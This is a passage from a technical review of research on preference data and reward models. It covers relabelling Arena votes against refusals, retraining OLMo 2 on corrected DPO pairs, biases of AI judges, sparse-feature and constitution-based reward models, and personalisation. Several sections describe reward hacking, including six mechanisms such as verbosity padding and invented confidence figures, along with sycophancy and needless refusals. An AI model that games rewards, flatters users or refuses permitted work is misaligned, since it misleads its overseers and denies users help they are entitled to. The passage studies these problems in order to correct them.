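Ivison and colleagues used older Arena releases than Movva and colleagues did, so the problem isn't confined to one batch of votes. Studies using other methods had similar results. Li and colleagues had found that on unsafe prompts, users least liked responses that admit a model's limits. Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in datasets by prompting language models and clustering the models' outputs. According to Movva and colleagues, that study also found that many Arena labels conflict with safety.

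### Reversing 1,000 labels

Because each pair has a value for the refusal feature, a developer can find the pairs where the preference is most obvious. Movva and colleagues ranked the Arena pairs by the size of this value and reversed the labels of the top pairs, so that the refusal became the chosen response. They then trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the relabelled data.

RewardBench 2 is a benchmark for reward models. The model scores four responses to a prompt and passes if the right one gets the highest score, so chance is 25%. The reward model trained on unaltered votes passed only 8.9% of the safety tests. That is so far below chance that the model must have learned to prefer unsafe responses, rather than just failing to learn about safety.

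After 1,000 reversals, the pass rate rose to 46.2%. Scores on the rest of the benchmark, including maths and instruction following, stayed within the original model's 95% confidence interval. This is a large gain from a small change to the data, but the reward model still fails more than half of the safety tests, so it is not enough on its own to make a language model safe.

It is also unclear whether the new reward model favours needless refusals. The feature is calculated from the responses without the prompt, so refusing a harmless request can score as high as refusing a dangerous one. Movva and colleagues report no test for this. The stable scores on other tasks are weak evidence against it, because a maths problem rarely gives a model reason to refuse.

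The four examples shown from the top of the list are all requests for fiction. In one, the winning response is a story about a woman tempted by her dog, and in another it is an interview with a plane-crash survivor who hints that she ate the other passengers. Many developers would want a model to refuse the dog story, but the interview is dark comedy of a kind that people publish. Reversing the vote for the interview trains the reward model to score a refusal above a macabre joke.

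A developer could reduce the risk by checking, before reversing a label, that the request is harmful and that the user voted against the refusal. As described, the procedure reverses every label at the top of the list, including any where the user chose the refusal. There are probably few of these, but reversing them would reward the unsafe response.

Relabelling by this one feature also leaves other unsafe preferences in place. Users favoured sexual content even in pairs where neither response refused, and reversing votes about refusals does not change the votes on those pairs.

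### The effect on model rankings

Movva and colleagues also recalculated Arena's model rankings with the same 1,000 labels reversed. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead corresponds to a predicted win rate of 57%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, which would raise a predicted win rate from 50% to 66%, and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high Arena scores tended to lose more points, which suggests that they refuse less often.

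These movements are surprisingly large for 1,000 reversed votes. Each reversal changes the results of two models, so 2,000 results changed in all. A model has to have about 7% of its results change to move 50 points. If 16 models moved that far, they had at most about 2,000 votes each on average. The rankings therefore probably come from a much smaller sample than the millions of votes behind the public leaderboard, and the scores may have wide margins of error.

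The adjusted ranking is also hard to interpret. A model gains whenever it refused in one of the 1,000 pairs, whether or not the refusal was sensible, and the rest of its score still reflects what users liked. Someone choosing a model would learn more from separate scores for users' preferences and safety.

### Retraining a language model, and deleting pairs instead

Movva and colleagues trained only a reward model for this experiment, and a better reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Ivison and colleagues trained one reward model on the UltraFeedback dataset and another of the same size on a mixture of six datasets. The mixture raised the score on the original RewardBench from 61.0 to 79.8. But the language model trained with the higher-scoring reward model averaged slightly lower across their tests, at 61.6 compared with 62.2.

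Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, retrained a language model after correcting preference data labelled by an AI judge rather than by Arena users. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its 378,341 DPO training pairs. Before DPO, the model refused nearly all harmful requests. Afterwards, it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words". Part of the cause was training pairs in which GPT-4o, the judge, had scored complying with a harmful request above refusing it.

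To find these pairs, Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activations differ between refusing and complying. They then ranked every training pair by how closely the difference between its chosen and rejected responses matched the difference between refusing and complying. They deleted or reversed the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training. As a control, they did the same with random pairs. The table shows how often the retrained models gave harmful responses to 120 test prompts. The original DPO model did so 7.63% of the time.

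| Pairs changed | Top-ranked, deleted | Top-ranked, reversed | Random, deleted | Random, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13% | 6.38% | 6.78% | 7.68% |
| 12,000 | 3.30% | 6.33% | 8.18% | 5.16% |
| 30,000 | 2.86% | 1.66% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

Reversing 30,000 pairs gave the lowest rate, but deleting pairs worked better than reversing them at 3,000 and 12,000. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that reversal needs a minimum number of corrected pairs to overcome the noise in the rest. However, reversing 30,000 random pairs also lowered the rate, to 4.96%, and 12,000 random reversals did better than 12,000 targeted ones. Some of reversal's benefit may come from weakening the DPO training as a whole, which would leave the model closer to its earlier tendency to refuse. Random deletions had little effect, so the benefit of targeted deletion is easier to attribute to the choice of pairs.

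The best method also depends on how one ranks the pairs. When a language model ranked them by how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one, deleting just 3,000 pairs lowered the rate to 3.48%. For a small correction, having a model read the responses may work better than comparing activations.

Deletion might be less effective for a reward model trained on Arena. OLMo already refused harmful requests before DPO, so removing bad pairs helped it keep doing so. A reward model has to learn from the votes how to score a refusal. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 pairs with a refusal and an unsafe response, and the unsafe response won 2,700 of them. If a developer deletes 1,000 of those wins, the unsafe response still wins 85% of the remaining pairs. Reversing those 1,000 wins instead would lower its share to 57%. Training the Arena reward model on both versions of the data would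 show how much this matters.

Xiao and Aranguri tested for needless refusals with XSTest's safe prompts. The share that the model refused rose from 6.8% to 9.2% after 30,000 deletions and to 11.2% after 30,000 reversals. Each figure has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so chance may explain some of the rise. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, fell from 72.5% to 68.2% after the reversals but did not fall after the deletions.

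Reversing labels at random did almost the same harm, with 10.8% of safe prompts refused and 68.5% accuracy in maths. The harm seems to come from reversing many labels, regardless of which pairs they belong to. Reversing only 1,000 Arena labels may do much less harm, which would be consistent with the stable scores on the rest of RewardBench 2.

Another approach is to delete pairs that don't help a model tell safe responses from unsafe ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that a DPO-trained model became much safer when the researchers removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe.

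None of these corrections will work if the fault is spread thinly across the data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that using Xiao and Aranguri's method to delete 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy. The researchers concluded that many pairs each contribute a little. Their ranking may also have missed some relevant pairs, because it used activations from the models before and after DPO, whereas Xiao and Aranguri got better results using only the earlier model. Refusals are relatively easy to target because it is usually obvious from a single response whether the model refused.

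### Whether developers should overrule users' votes

The best argument for overruling a vote is that the voter may not be the person at risk. If a model explains how to poison someone, the user who asked may be delighted with the answer, but the victim does not get to vote on it. Nobody asked Arena users what a product with millions of users should be allowed to write. Leaving their votes unchanged is also a choice, because a developer who trains on them accepts the loss of safety that Ivison and colleagues measured. Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them, as many seem to have done with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

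But votes against refusals can also be legitimate complaints, because models do refuse harmless requests and voting is one of the few ways users can object. Reversing such a vote records the objection as an endorsement of the refusal. Relabelling would work just as well on other features. A developer could reverse votes about politics, or about criticism of the company, and still advertise the model as trained on human preferences, and users would be unlikely to notice.

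The argument from harm to other people is strong for instructions on poisoning someone and weak for tasteless fiction. The refusal feature doesn't separate the two, so it is better suited to finding doubtful votes than to deciding which ones to reverse. A developer could instead list the kinds of request a model should refuse, check each doubtful pair against the list, and publish the number of labels changed. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* used a similar rule for its training data, putting safety first and choosing the more helpful response when both were safe. Under a rule like this, users' tastes still decide between acceptable responses.

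Deletion is the better choice where it works about as well as reversal, because deleting a vote ignores the user's opinion, while reversing it records the opposite opinion as theirs. This matters most for a public leaderboard, which people read as a record of what users chose.

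## Reading the preferences of reward models and AI judges

A safety reviewer who knows every feature that predicts votes in a preference dataset could still be wrong about the reward model trained on it, because many rules fit the same votes, and which one the reward model learns depends partly on the language model it started from. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three reward models from the Skywork family. These share a training pipeline, so a description of the training data would be much the same for all three, but they start from different language models. The researchers took questions on which each reward model normally gave the correct answer the highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. One model favoured agreeing with the user 24% of the time, another 31%, and the smallest 43%.

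AI judges, rather than people, now supply many preference labels, including those for the Tulu 3 mixture and for the OLMo 2 pairs that Xiao and Aranguri corrected. A reward model trained on such labels learns the judge's preferences, so a reviewer needs to know those preferences too.

### Where AI judges and people disagree

Wedgwood and colleagues had GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview choose between pairs of responses that people had already voted on in Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM. Each judge agreed with the human vote on 68% to 71% of pairs, and the judges agreed with one another on about 82%. These rates alone don't show that the judges' preferences differ from people's, because people often disagree with one another too.

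The differences are clearer in individual features. Wedgwood and colleagues calculated the change in win rate for each sparse autoencoder feature separately for people and for each judge. The people and the judges chose between the same responses, so a gap between them can't come from the prompts or from the models that wrote the responses.

| Feature | Change in win rate, judges compared with people |
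|---|---|
| Fulfils a potentially sensitive request instead of refusing | Claude about 4 points lower; the other two closer to people |
| Fulfils an inappropriate or harmful request instead of refusing | Claude and GPT-5.1 about 6 points lower |
| Takes a personal stance without mentioning AI limitations | Negative for Claude, but not for people or the other judges |
| Stresses concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility | Positive for all three judges, negative for people |
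| Frames a situation as growth and resilience rather than emotion or empathy | Negative for everyone, but at least 7 points higher for people |

Replacing human voters with these judges would therefore reward refusals somewhat more. The gaps are small compared with the 31 points that a response loses by refusing in Arena, so AI labels would probably not remove the problem that Movva and colleagues found there. The human figure is also an average over three groups of annotators with different preferences, so a judge could be close to one group and far from another.

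The judges have faults unrelated to values. Claude chose the second response 61% of the time, although the order was random. If its choices are otherwise stable, swapping the two responses would reverse its verdict on at least 22% of pairs. Noise like this pulls every measured effect towards zero, so it may account for part of Claude's four-point gap on sensitive requests.

GPT-5.1 chose responses from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the pairs where it chose the OpenAI response and people didn't, the feature for harmful requests was active, and Wedgwood and colleagues think this explains some of the difference. The explanation works only if the OpenAI response was the one that refused, which the paper doesn't make clear. If it complied instead, GPT-5.1 was favouring behaviour in OpenAI's models that it usually marks down.

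A second experiment used 10,418 pairs of Reddit comments giving academic or legal advice. Reddit users appeared to prefer shorter, less formal academic advice than GPT-5.1 did. On legal questions, they were more favourable to lawsuits, surveillance equipment and calling the police. But GPT-5.1 agreed with the Reddit votes only about 30% of the time, well below the 50% that guessing would give. The paper doesn't explain this. If the labels were accidentally reversed, the true agreement would be about 70%, which is what GPT-5.1 achieved on the other data. Until someone rules that out, the direction of these findings shouldn't be relied on.

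### Reward models built on sparse features

Another approach is to build a reward model whose parts a person can interpret. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, with a design called SARM. They started from a Llama 3 language model and ran about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text through it. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, halfway up its layers at the end of each passage. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations. In the smaller version, the autoencoder has about 49,000 features, of which 144 are active for any one text.

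Next, they threw away the upper half of the language model and put the autoencoder's encoder, the part that computes the features, in its place. They froze the encoder and gave each feature one weight. The reward for a response is

$$r = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + \dots + z_M w_M$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is at the end of the response, and $w_i$ is its weight. Finally, they trained the weights and the remaining layers of the language model on a preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry objective.

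SARM computes its reward score from its features, whereas the features in *What's In My Human Feedback* describe differences between responses in a dataset. GPT-4o named each SARM feature based on passages that activated it. Feature 17289, "harmful actions and advice", has a weight of −0.000877, so an activation of 100 would lower the reward by about 0.09, regardless of the other features' activations.

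The sum is exact, but the feature names are less precise. Feature 60427, "ethical considerations", has a positive weight, but one of the three passages illustrating it is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions. A reviewer who trusted the name could conclude that the model rewards ethics when it may be rewarding polite endings. Unlike Movva and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues don't report testing the names on new passages.

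The features' meanings may also shift during training. The encoder stays fixed, but the layers below it keep changing and can learn to pass useful information through a feature that used to mean something else. Replacing the pretrained encoder with a random layer of the same size lowered the RewardBench 2 score only from 73.6 to 68.4. The pretrained features helped, but much of the accuracy didn't depend on them.

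SARM makes a reward model easier to adjust. Zhang and colleagues found the feature most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts rose, while the distribution of all other scores barely changed. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the adjusted model ranked safe responses above unsafe ones more often, or whether it also favoured needless refusals.

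*SparseRM* is a lighter variant by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025). It leaves the language model unchanged and uses a sparse autoencoder trained by other researchers. It compares how often each feature is active in chosen and rejected responses, then selects the 128 features that lean most towards chosen responses and the 128 that lean most towards rejected ones. Each feature has a direction in the model's activations, and SparseRM measures how far a response's activation extends along each of the 256 directions. A small network turns these measurements into a score.

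Only that small network needs training, and it has less than 1% as many adjustable parameters as the reward models in the comparison. About 1,000 labelled pairs were enough for each task. The network is somewhat hard to interpret, because it mixes the 256 measurements and so no feature has a single weight to inspect.

### Where simpler methods do better

Sparse features often predict preferences slightly less well than simpler alternatives. Liu and colleagues compared several inputs to the same kind of scorer, using activations from the Gemma 2 9B language model. The table shows how often each version ranked a pair correctly on two safety datasets and one about truthfulness.

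| Input to the scorer | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements along 256 selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| The full activation | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Sparse feature values | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Measurements along random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |

The full activation did at least as well as SparseRM on every dataset. The sparse values themselves did about as well as random directions, probably because most of them are zero for any given response. Selecting directions with the autoencoder improved results by one to three percentage points over choosing them at random.

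SparseRM's advantage appeared when Liu and colleagues used the scorers to filter training data for a language model. The model trained on data filtered with SparseRM scored 79.9% on SafeRLHF, compared with 78.7% for the one that used the full activation, and the gaps on the other two datasets were smaller. They argue that selected directions work better on text unlike the training data. That may be right, but with 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error on each SafeRLHF score is about two and a half points, which is larger than the 1.2-point gap.

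Other comparisons gave similar results. In Wedgwood and colleagues' study, PCA predicted each judge's choices slightly better than the sparse autoencoder, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 against 0.61 to 0.66, though few of PCA's features had reliable names. The largest SARM model had the best overall score of the models compared on RewardBench 2, but its safety score of 91.3 was below those of five of the eight open models. The two smaller SARM models had the lowest overall scores. A reviewer may accept a small loss of accuracy in exchange for readable features, but the loss is harder to justify if the features' names are unreliable.

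### Which biases a simple correction can remove

Most reward models have no named features to read, so reviewers have to test their behaviour. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for five biases and asked which biases a simple correction could reduce. Three were Skywork models, one of which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when they wrote the paper. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI and an older, weaker one based on the language model DeBERTa.

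The correction starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as long and short correct answers to the same questions. Subtracting the average activation for one set from the average for the other gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1. The method then removes the part of a response's activation $h$ that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and the direction for length is (1, 0), the corrected activation is (0, 4). The reward model's final layer then scores the response without the length information, and the model doesn't need to be retrained.

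Fein and colleagues measured length bias using school maths problems. They compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of 171 words, and then with a padded correct one of 477. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. DeBERTa chose it more often when it was padded, showing the familiar bias towards length. Several newer models chose it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. A reviewer who read only the curated data might have missed this and concluded that the length bias was fixed.

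The correction narrowed these gaps. It also worked outside maths, reducing the correlation between DeBERTa's scores and response length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. But removing the bias made little practical difference when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to new maths problems, where average accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

All five reward models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure", and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with that phrase. Movva and colleagues had found a similar preference in the HH-RLHF votes. After the correction, the reward models scored direct answers higher where they had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked them incorrectly.

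Too strong a correction can make a reward model worse. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. The full correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. Half the correction left the second model's correlation about the same as before. Developers would have to tune the strength for each reward model.

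All five models showed position bias, favouring some answer positions over others, and the correction substantially reduced it in three of them. General accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only slightly with all the corrections combined, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Sycophancy was hard to remove without side effects. The Allen model backed a wrong suggestion from the user 58% of the time and DeBERTa 63%, even on questions they could otherwise get right. Fein and colleagues removed the direction for agreeing with the user, but this also made the reward models less likely to back users who were right, or caused other losses. Agreement is often good evidence that an answer is correct, so a reward model may represent the two in overlapping ways. For a safety reviewer, this is the most worrying of the five results, because OpenAI's user-approval tests failed to catch sycophancy in GPT-4o.

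Fein and colleagues also count a preference for particular models' writing styles among the resistant biases. They measured how much more probable each of 4,800 responses was under one language model than under a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This evidence is weaker because the test doesn't control for quality. If one model's responses are typically better, an unbiased reward model would also score them higher.

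### Testing a reason by editing the response

A feature can correlate with reward without causing it. Suppose responses with numbered lists get higher scores. The reward model may be rewarding the lists themselves, or the detail that tends to come with them. Training it to ignore lists would help only in the first case.

Votes rarely show whether a feature such as a list caused a preference, because researchers can't ask an Arena user from 2023 to vote again on the same response without the list. With a reward model, they can score as many edited versions of a response as they write. If adding a list and changing nothing else raises the score, the list caused the rise. This is a counterfactual test, which compares what happened with what would have happened if one thing had been different.

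*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to train a language model that explains reward models. The explainer reads a prompt and two responses and proposes reasons why the reward model scored one higher. To test each reason, another language model adds the behaviour described to the lower-scoring response, which should raise the reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. Reasons that pass both tests become the chosen examples in DPO training, and reasons that fail become the rejected ones.

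One of their examples uses the prompt "Why can cattle fly?" The proposed reason is that the better response answers directly before giving context.

| Edit | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|
| Add "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker response | 0.297 | 3.031 |
| Put the explanation before the direct answer in the stronger response | 7.062 | 5.750 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first change means the edited response should beat the original 94% of the time, and the second means the original should beat the edited response 79% of the time. Both changes go in the predicted direction, so the reason passes.

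Even here, the edits changed more than directness. The weaker response had rambled about cattle that "have wings or the ability to fly", so the added sentence also made it clearer. The second edit also reworded the explanation, which may itself have affected the reward. The example is good evidence that each edit affected the reward, but weaker evidence that directness was the cause.

He et al. had an AI judge rate the quality of their edits, which averaged above 9 out of 10. That average wouldn't show whether the rewriting model tends to improve the writing when it adds something and worsen it when it removes something. An earlier method that they cite reduces this problem by rewriting each response twice, so that both versions being compared have been through the rewriting model.

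A reason can describe a real difference between two responses without explaining why one scored higher. He and colleagues tested three reasons for each of 300 new pairs. For one reward model, a judge matched the best explainer's reasons to the higher-scoring response 92% of the time, so nearly all of them described a real difference. But only 48% passed both editing tests, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's reasons and 21% of reasons chosen from a preset list of attributes. If each edit moved the reward up or down at random, a quarter would pass. A reason that fails isn't necessarily wrong, since the edit may have been poor.

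### Six ways to raise a reward without a better answer

He and colleagues next looked for reward hacking, which raises the reward without improving the response. They generated reasons for 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, kept those that passed the editing tests, and grouped the suspicious ones into six mechanisms. To illustrate the mechanisms, they rewrote a one-line answer that said a model's accuracy should be around 70%.

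| Mechanism | What the rewrite does to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | Says the same thing twice |
| Polished prestige style | Replaces plain words with formal ones |
| Contextual mirroring | Repeats details from the user's question |
| Scope broadening | Mentions related measures nobody asked about |
| Assertive decisiveness | Changes "can expect" to "should expect" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | Adds a claim of 80–90% confidence |

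The paper doesn't report rewards for these rewrites, so they illustrate each mechanism but don't show how much it affects the reward. The last one seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalise uncertainty. Both could be true if "I'm not sure" lowers a reward model's score but a precise-looking figure raises it.

To correct the reward models, He and colleagues took pairs from an existing preference dataset and rewrote the rejected response to include one of the mechanisms. They left the chosen response unchanged and checked that it was still better. Unlike relabelling, this method doesn't reverse any votes. Fine-tuning on these pairs teaches the reward model not to prefer a worse answer for its padding or polish. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether reward models wrongly reward such tricks, alongside the effect of fine-tuning on the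 same amount of ordinary preference data.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX (8B) | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork (1.7B) | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

More than half of each gain came from the extra training itself, regardless of what the data contained. Targeting the mechanisms added about three points for the first two models and less than half a point for Skywork. Skywork's score on the benchmark's sycophancy questions fell from 79.5 to 77.1, another sign that sycophancy is harder to remove than padding.

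The method could also create a new bias. It puts every example of quantified uncertainty in a rejected response, so the reward model may learn to penalise genuine error margins as well as invented ones. He and colleagues don't test for this.

### Rewards written as named principles

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) build the reward from explicit criteria, so they don't have to discover a reward model's reasons afterwards. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 specific criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them. A language model scores each response on every criterion used, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. SARM's reward is also a weighted sum, but here people know what each part should measure before training begins.

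To get the weights, Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank responses according to the same constitution, then fitted a separate set of weights to each model's rankings. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but only the weights fitted to GPT-OSS's rankings penalised it. The weights for Gemma 3 rewarded it, and Qwen3's weight for it was near zero.

Because sycophancy had its own weight, the researchers could see the problem and adjust that weight. To measure sycophancy, they designed a counterfactual test in which a model rated the same text twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Raising the penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings, including for kinds of text left out of training.

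Named criteria can also keep a language model from learning a bias in the training labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered the labels on job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Language models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias and carried it over to film recommendations. Those trained with the named criteria changed little, because their reward model had no direct way to represent the stereotype. Its criteria record whether a response treats men and women differently, but not which of them it favours.

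Being able to see the weights doesn't resolve conflicts between goals. When Gaebler and colleagues increased the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became both more helpful and more harmful. Inspecting the weights also can't reveal a fault that none of the criteria describes. The experiments used the reward only to pick the best of a fixed set of responses for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would optimise the reward much more strongly, and could teach a model to get high scores from the language model that scores the criteria without meeting them.

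## Personalising one formatting preference for each annotator

When a reward is a weighted sum of named features, developers can give different people different weights. Most annotators in Community Alignment vote for lists over prose, but some vote for prose. A reward model trained on everyone's votes will favour lists for all of them. Movva and colleagues tried to correct this by giving each annotator their own weight for prose, while keeping every other weight the same for everybody.

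### How much annotators differ

Movva and colleagues call a feature subjective if its effect on votes differs between annotators. To measure this, they took their regression linking a feature to votes and gave each annotator $a$ a separate coefficient:

$$\Pr(y = 1) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_{j,a} z_j + \gamma \ell_\Delta), \qquad \beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

As before, $z_j$ is how much more response A shows feature $j$ than response B, and $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in length. The second part assumes that the annotators' coefficients are normally distributed with mean $\beta_j$ and standard deviation $\tau_j$, which makes this a random-slopes model. If $\tau_j$ is zero, the feature affects everyone's votes equally, and a larger $\tau_j$ means the feature is more subjective.

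The researchers first fitted the regression to each annotator's votes separately. The coefficients would vary even if all annotators had the same tastes, because each comes from a limited number of noisy votes. A second stage therefore removed the variation that noise would produce. For example, if the separate coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.5 and a typical standard error of 0.3, the standard deviation that remains, $\tau$, is roughly $\sqrt{0.5^2 - 0.3^2} = 0.4$.

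The most subjective feature was prose rather than an itemised list, with a mean coefficient of −0.37 and a $\tau$ of 0.42. The next highest $\tau$ was 0.22. A coefficient of zero means that an annotator doesn't care about the format, and zero is 0.88 standard deviations above the mean ($0.37 / 0.42$). About 19% of a normal curve lies above that point, so a sizeable minority can prefer prose even though the average annotator dislikes it. Movva and colleagues put the minority at 18%, and rounding in the published values can explain the difference.

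The table divides the curve into slices. The last column gives the chance that an annotator picks the response with more prose when the two responses differ by one standard deviation in $z_j$ and are otherwise evenly matched.

| Annotator's coefficient | Share of annotators | Chance of picking prose |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.79 | 16% | Under 31% |
| −0.79 to −0.37 | 34% | 31% to 41% |
| −0.37 to 0 | 31% | 41% to 50% |
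| 0 to 0.47 | 17% | 50% to 62% |
| Above 0.47 | 2% | Over 62% |

Most of the annotators who prefer prose therefore prefer it only mildly. The 18% is also an estimate that assumes a normal curve, since nobody counted these annotators. If annotators fall into two camps, one for lists and one for prose, the true share could be quite different.

The same calculation for other features shows why $\tau$ is a better measure of disagreement than the size of the minority.

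| Feature | Mean | $\tau$ | Share whose preference opposes the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts text in plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Stresses environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Offers cultural or spiritual reflections, not practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Gives direct, practical suggestions without ethical or philosophical critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
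| Doesn't discuss food or cooking | 0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

Food has the largest minority, but nearly all the coefficients are close to zero, so hardly any annotators care either way. An average near zero can also come from strong opposing preferences that cancel out, but then $\tau$ would be large.

Movva and colleagues checked the ranking by splitting the annotators in half and calculating $\tau$ for all 31 features in each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, so the order is fairly stable. The check included only annotators with at least 200 annotations, whose tastes may differ from those of people who annotate less.

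### Learning a new annotator's preference

To test personalisation, Movva and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients to the votes of the less active half of the annotators. For each of the more active annotators, they then used 1 to 16 conversations to estimate an offset $\delta_a$, the gap between that person's coefficient for prose and the shared one. They tested the result on the person's remaining conversations. Findeis and colleagues did not run such a test on their constitutions for single users.

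A handful of votes can easily mislead. Someone who picks prose three times in a row may love prose, or the prose responses may just have been better. The method therefore looks for the offset that minimises

$$-\sum \log \Pr(\text{the annotator's votes}) + \frac{\delta_a^2}{2\tau^2}$$

The first term is smaller when the offset explains the votes well. The second is a penalty that keeps the coefficient near the shared value unless the votes provide strong evidence for moving it. In statistical terms, the shared value is the prior. The penalty is weaker for a subjective feature, because its large $\tau$ makes unusual tastes more plausible.

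A rough calculation shows how quickly the estimate moves. When preferences are weak, $n$ votes on typical pairs give a coefficient with a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. The weight on the annotator's own votes is then

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 4/n} \approx \frac{n}{n + 23}$$

for $\tau = 0.42$, so the shared value counts for about as much as 23 votes. Suppose an annotator's own votes suggest a coefficient of +0.40. After six votes the estimate is −0.21, still on the side of lists. It reaches about zero after 23 votes and +0.25 after 91. For a feature with a $\tau$ of 0.22, the shared value counts for about 83 votes, so learning a person's taste takes much longer. Movva and colleagues say that Community Alignment has too few votes per person to estimate many features at once.

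Choosing the right examples speeds up learning an annotator's preference. We learn a lot about whether an annotator prefers prose when one response is all prose and the other all bullet points, but nothing when both use lists. Under the model, a pair whose responses differ by three standard deviations on this feature gives about seven times as much information about an average annotator's coefficient as a pair that differs by one. Movva and colleagues found that, when they used only a few conversations, picking the pairs with the largest values of the feature gave bigger gains than picking at random.

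The gains were small, reaching about 1.1 points of AUC with 16 conversations (for example, from 0.69 to 0.70). This is expected, since most annotators' tastes are close to the average and many pairs hardly differ in format. The experiment only tested how well votes could be predicted, not whether people would be happier with a chatbot that adjusted its format this way.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did ask people to judge personalised chatbots. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second had extra DPO training on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third also learned a short numerical code for each participant, so it could personalise anything about its responses. The fourth had a written description of the participant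 in its prompt.

Participants rated the model with pooled training 4.3 points higher than the ordinary one on a scale of 0 to 100, and the individually trained model 5.8 points higher. Training on everyone's preferences, including the participant's own, therefore achieved about three-quarters of the gain from individual training. Personalising more features does not guarantee a large gain, at least with the amount of data PRISM has on each person. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that reward models built for personalisation did no better than the best generic ones, though its dataset had only one question per user.

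For a preference as simple as prose or lists, a developer could also just ask users. Learning from votes is more useful for people who never open a settings page, or who don't know what they prefer until they see it.

### Using demographic groups as a shortcut

A developer can learn little from a few votes, so they might start from the average for the user's age group or country instead of the average for everyone. Movva and colleagues found differences between groups. They compared a regression with one coefficient for everybody to one with a separate coefficient for each group, and counted a difference only if it passed a strict significance test.

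Annotators' preference between prose and lists varied with age, education and gender. Their preferences about plain prose drafts, traditional and cautious choices, and sustainability were linked to country. Political differences were clearest in preferences about cultural or spiritual reflections, followed by sustainability.

The published results give p-values for these differences but not their size or direction, and in a dataset this large even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The regressions also have no term for the individual annotator, so a few prolific annotators with strong preferences could make their whole group look different. This is most likely for prose and lists, where individuals differ most. The country results cover only English conversations.

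Even a real difference between groups may be of little use for predicting one person's preference. Suppose two equally large groups have mean coefficients for prose of −0.27 and −0.47, and the overall $\tau$ is 0.42. About 25% of the first group and 13% of the second would prefer prose, so most people in both groups would still prefer lists. Group membership would account for only about 6% of the variation between people.

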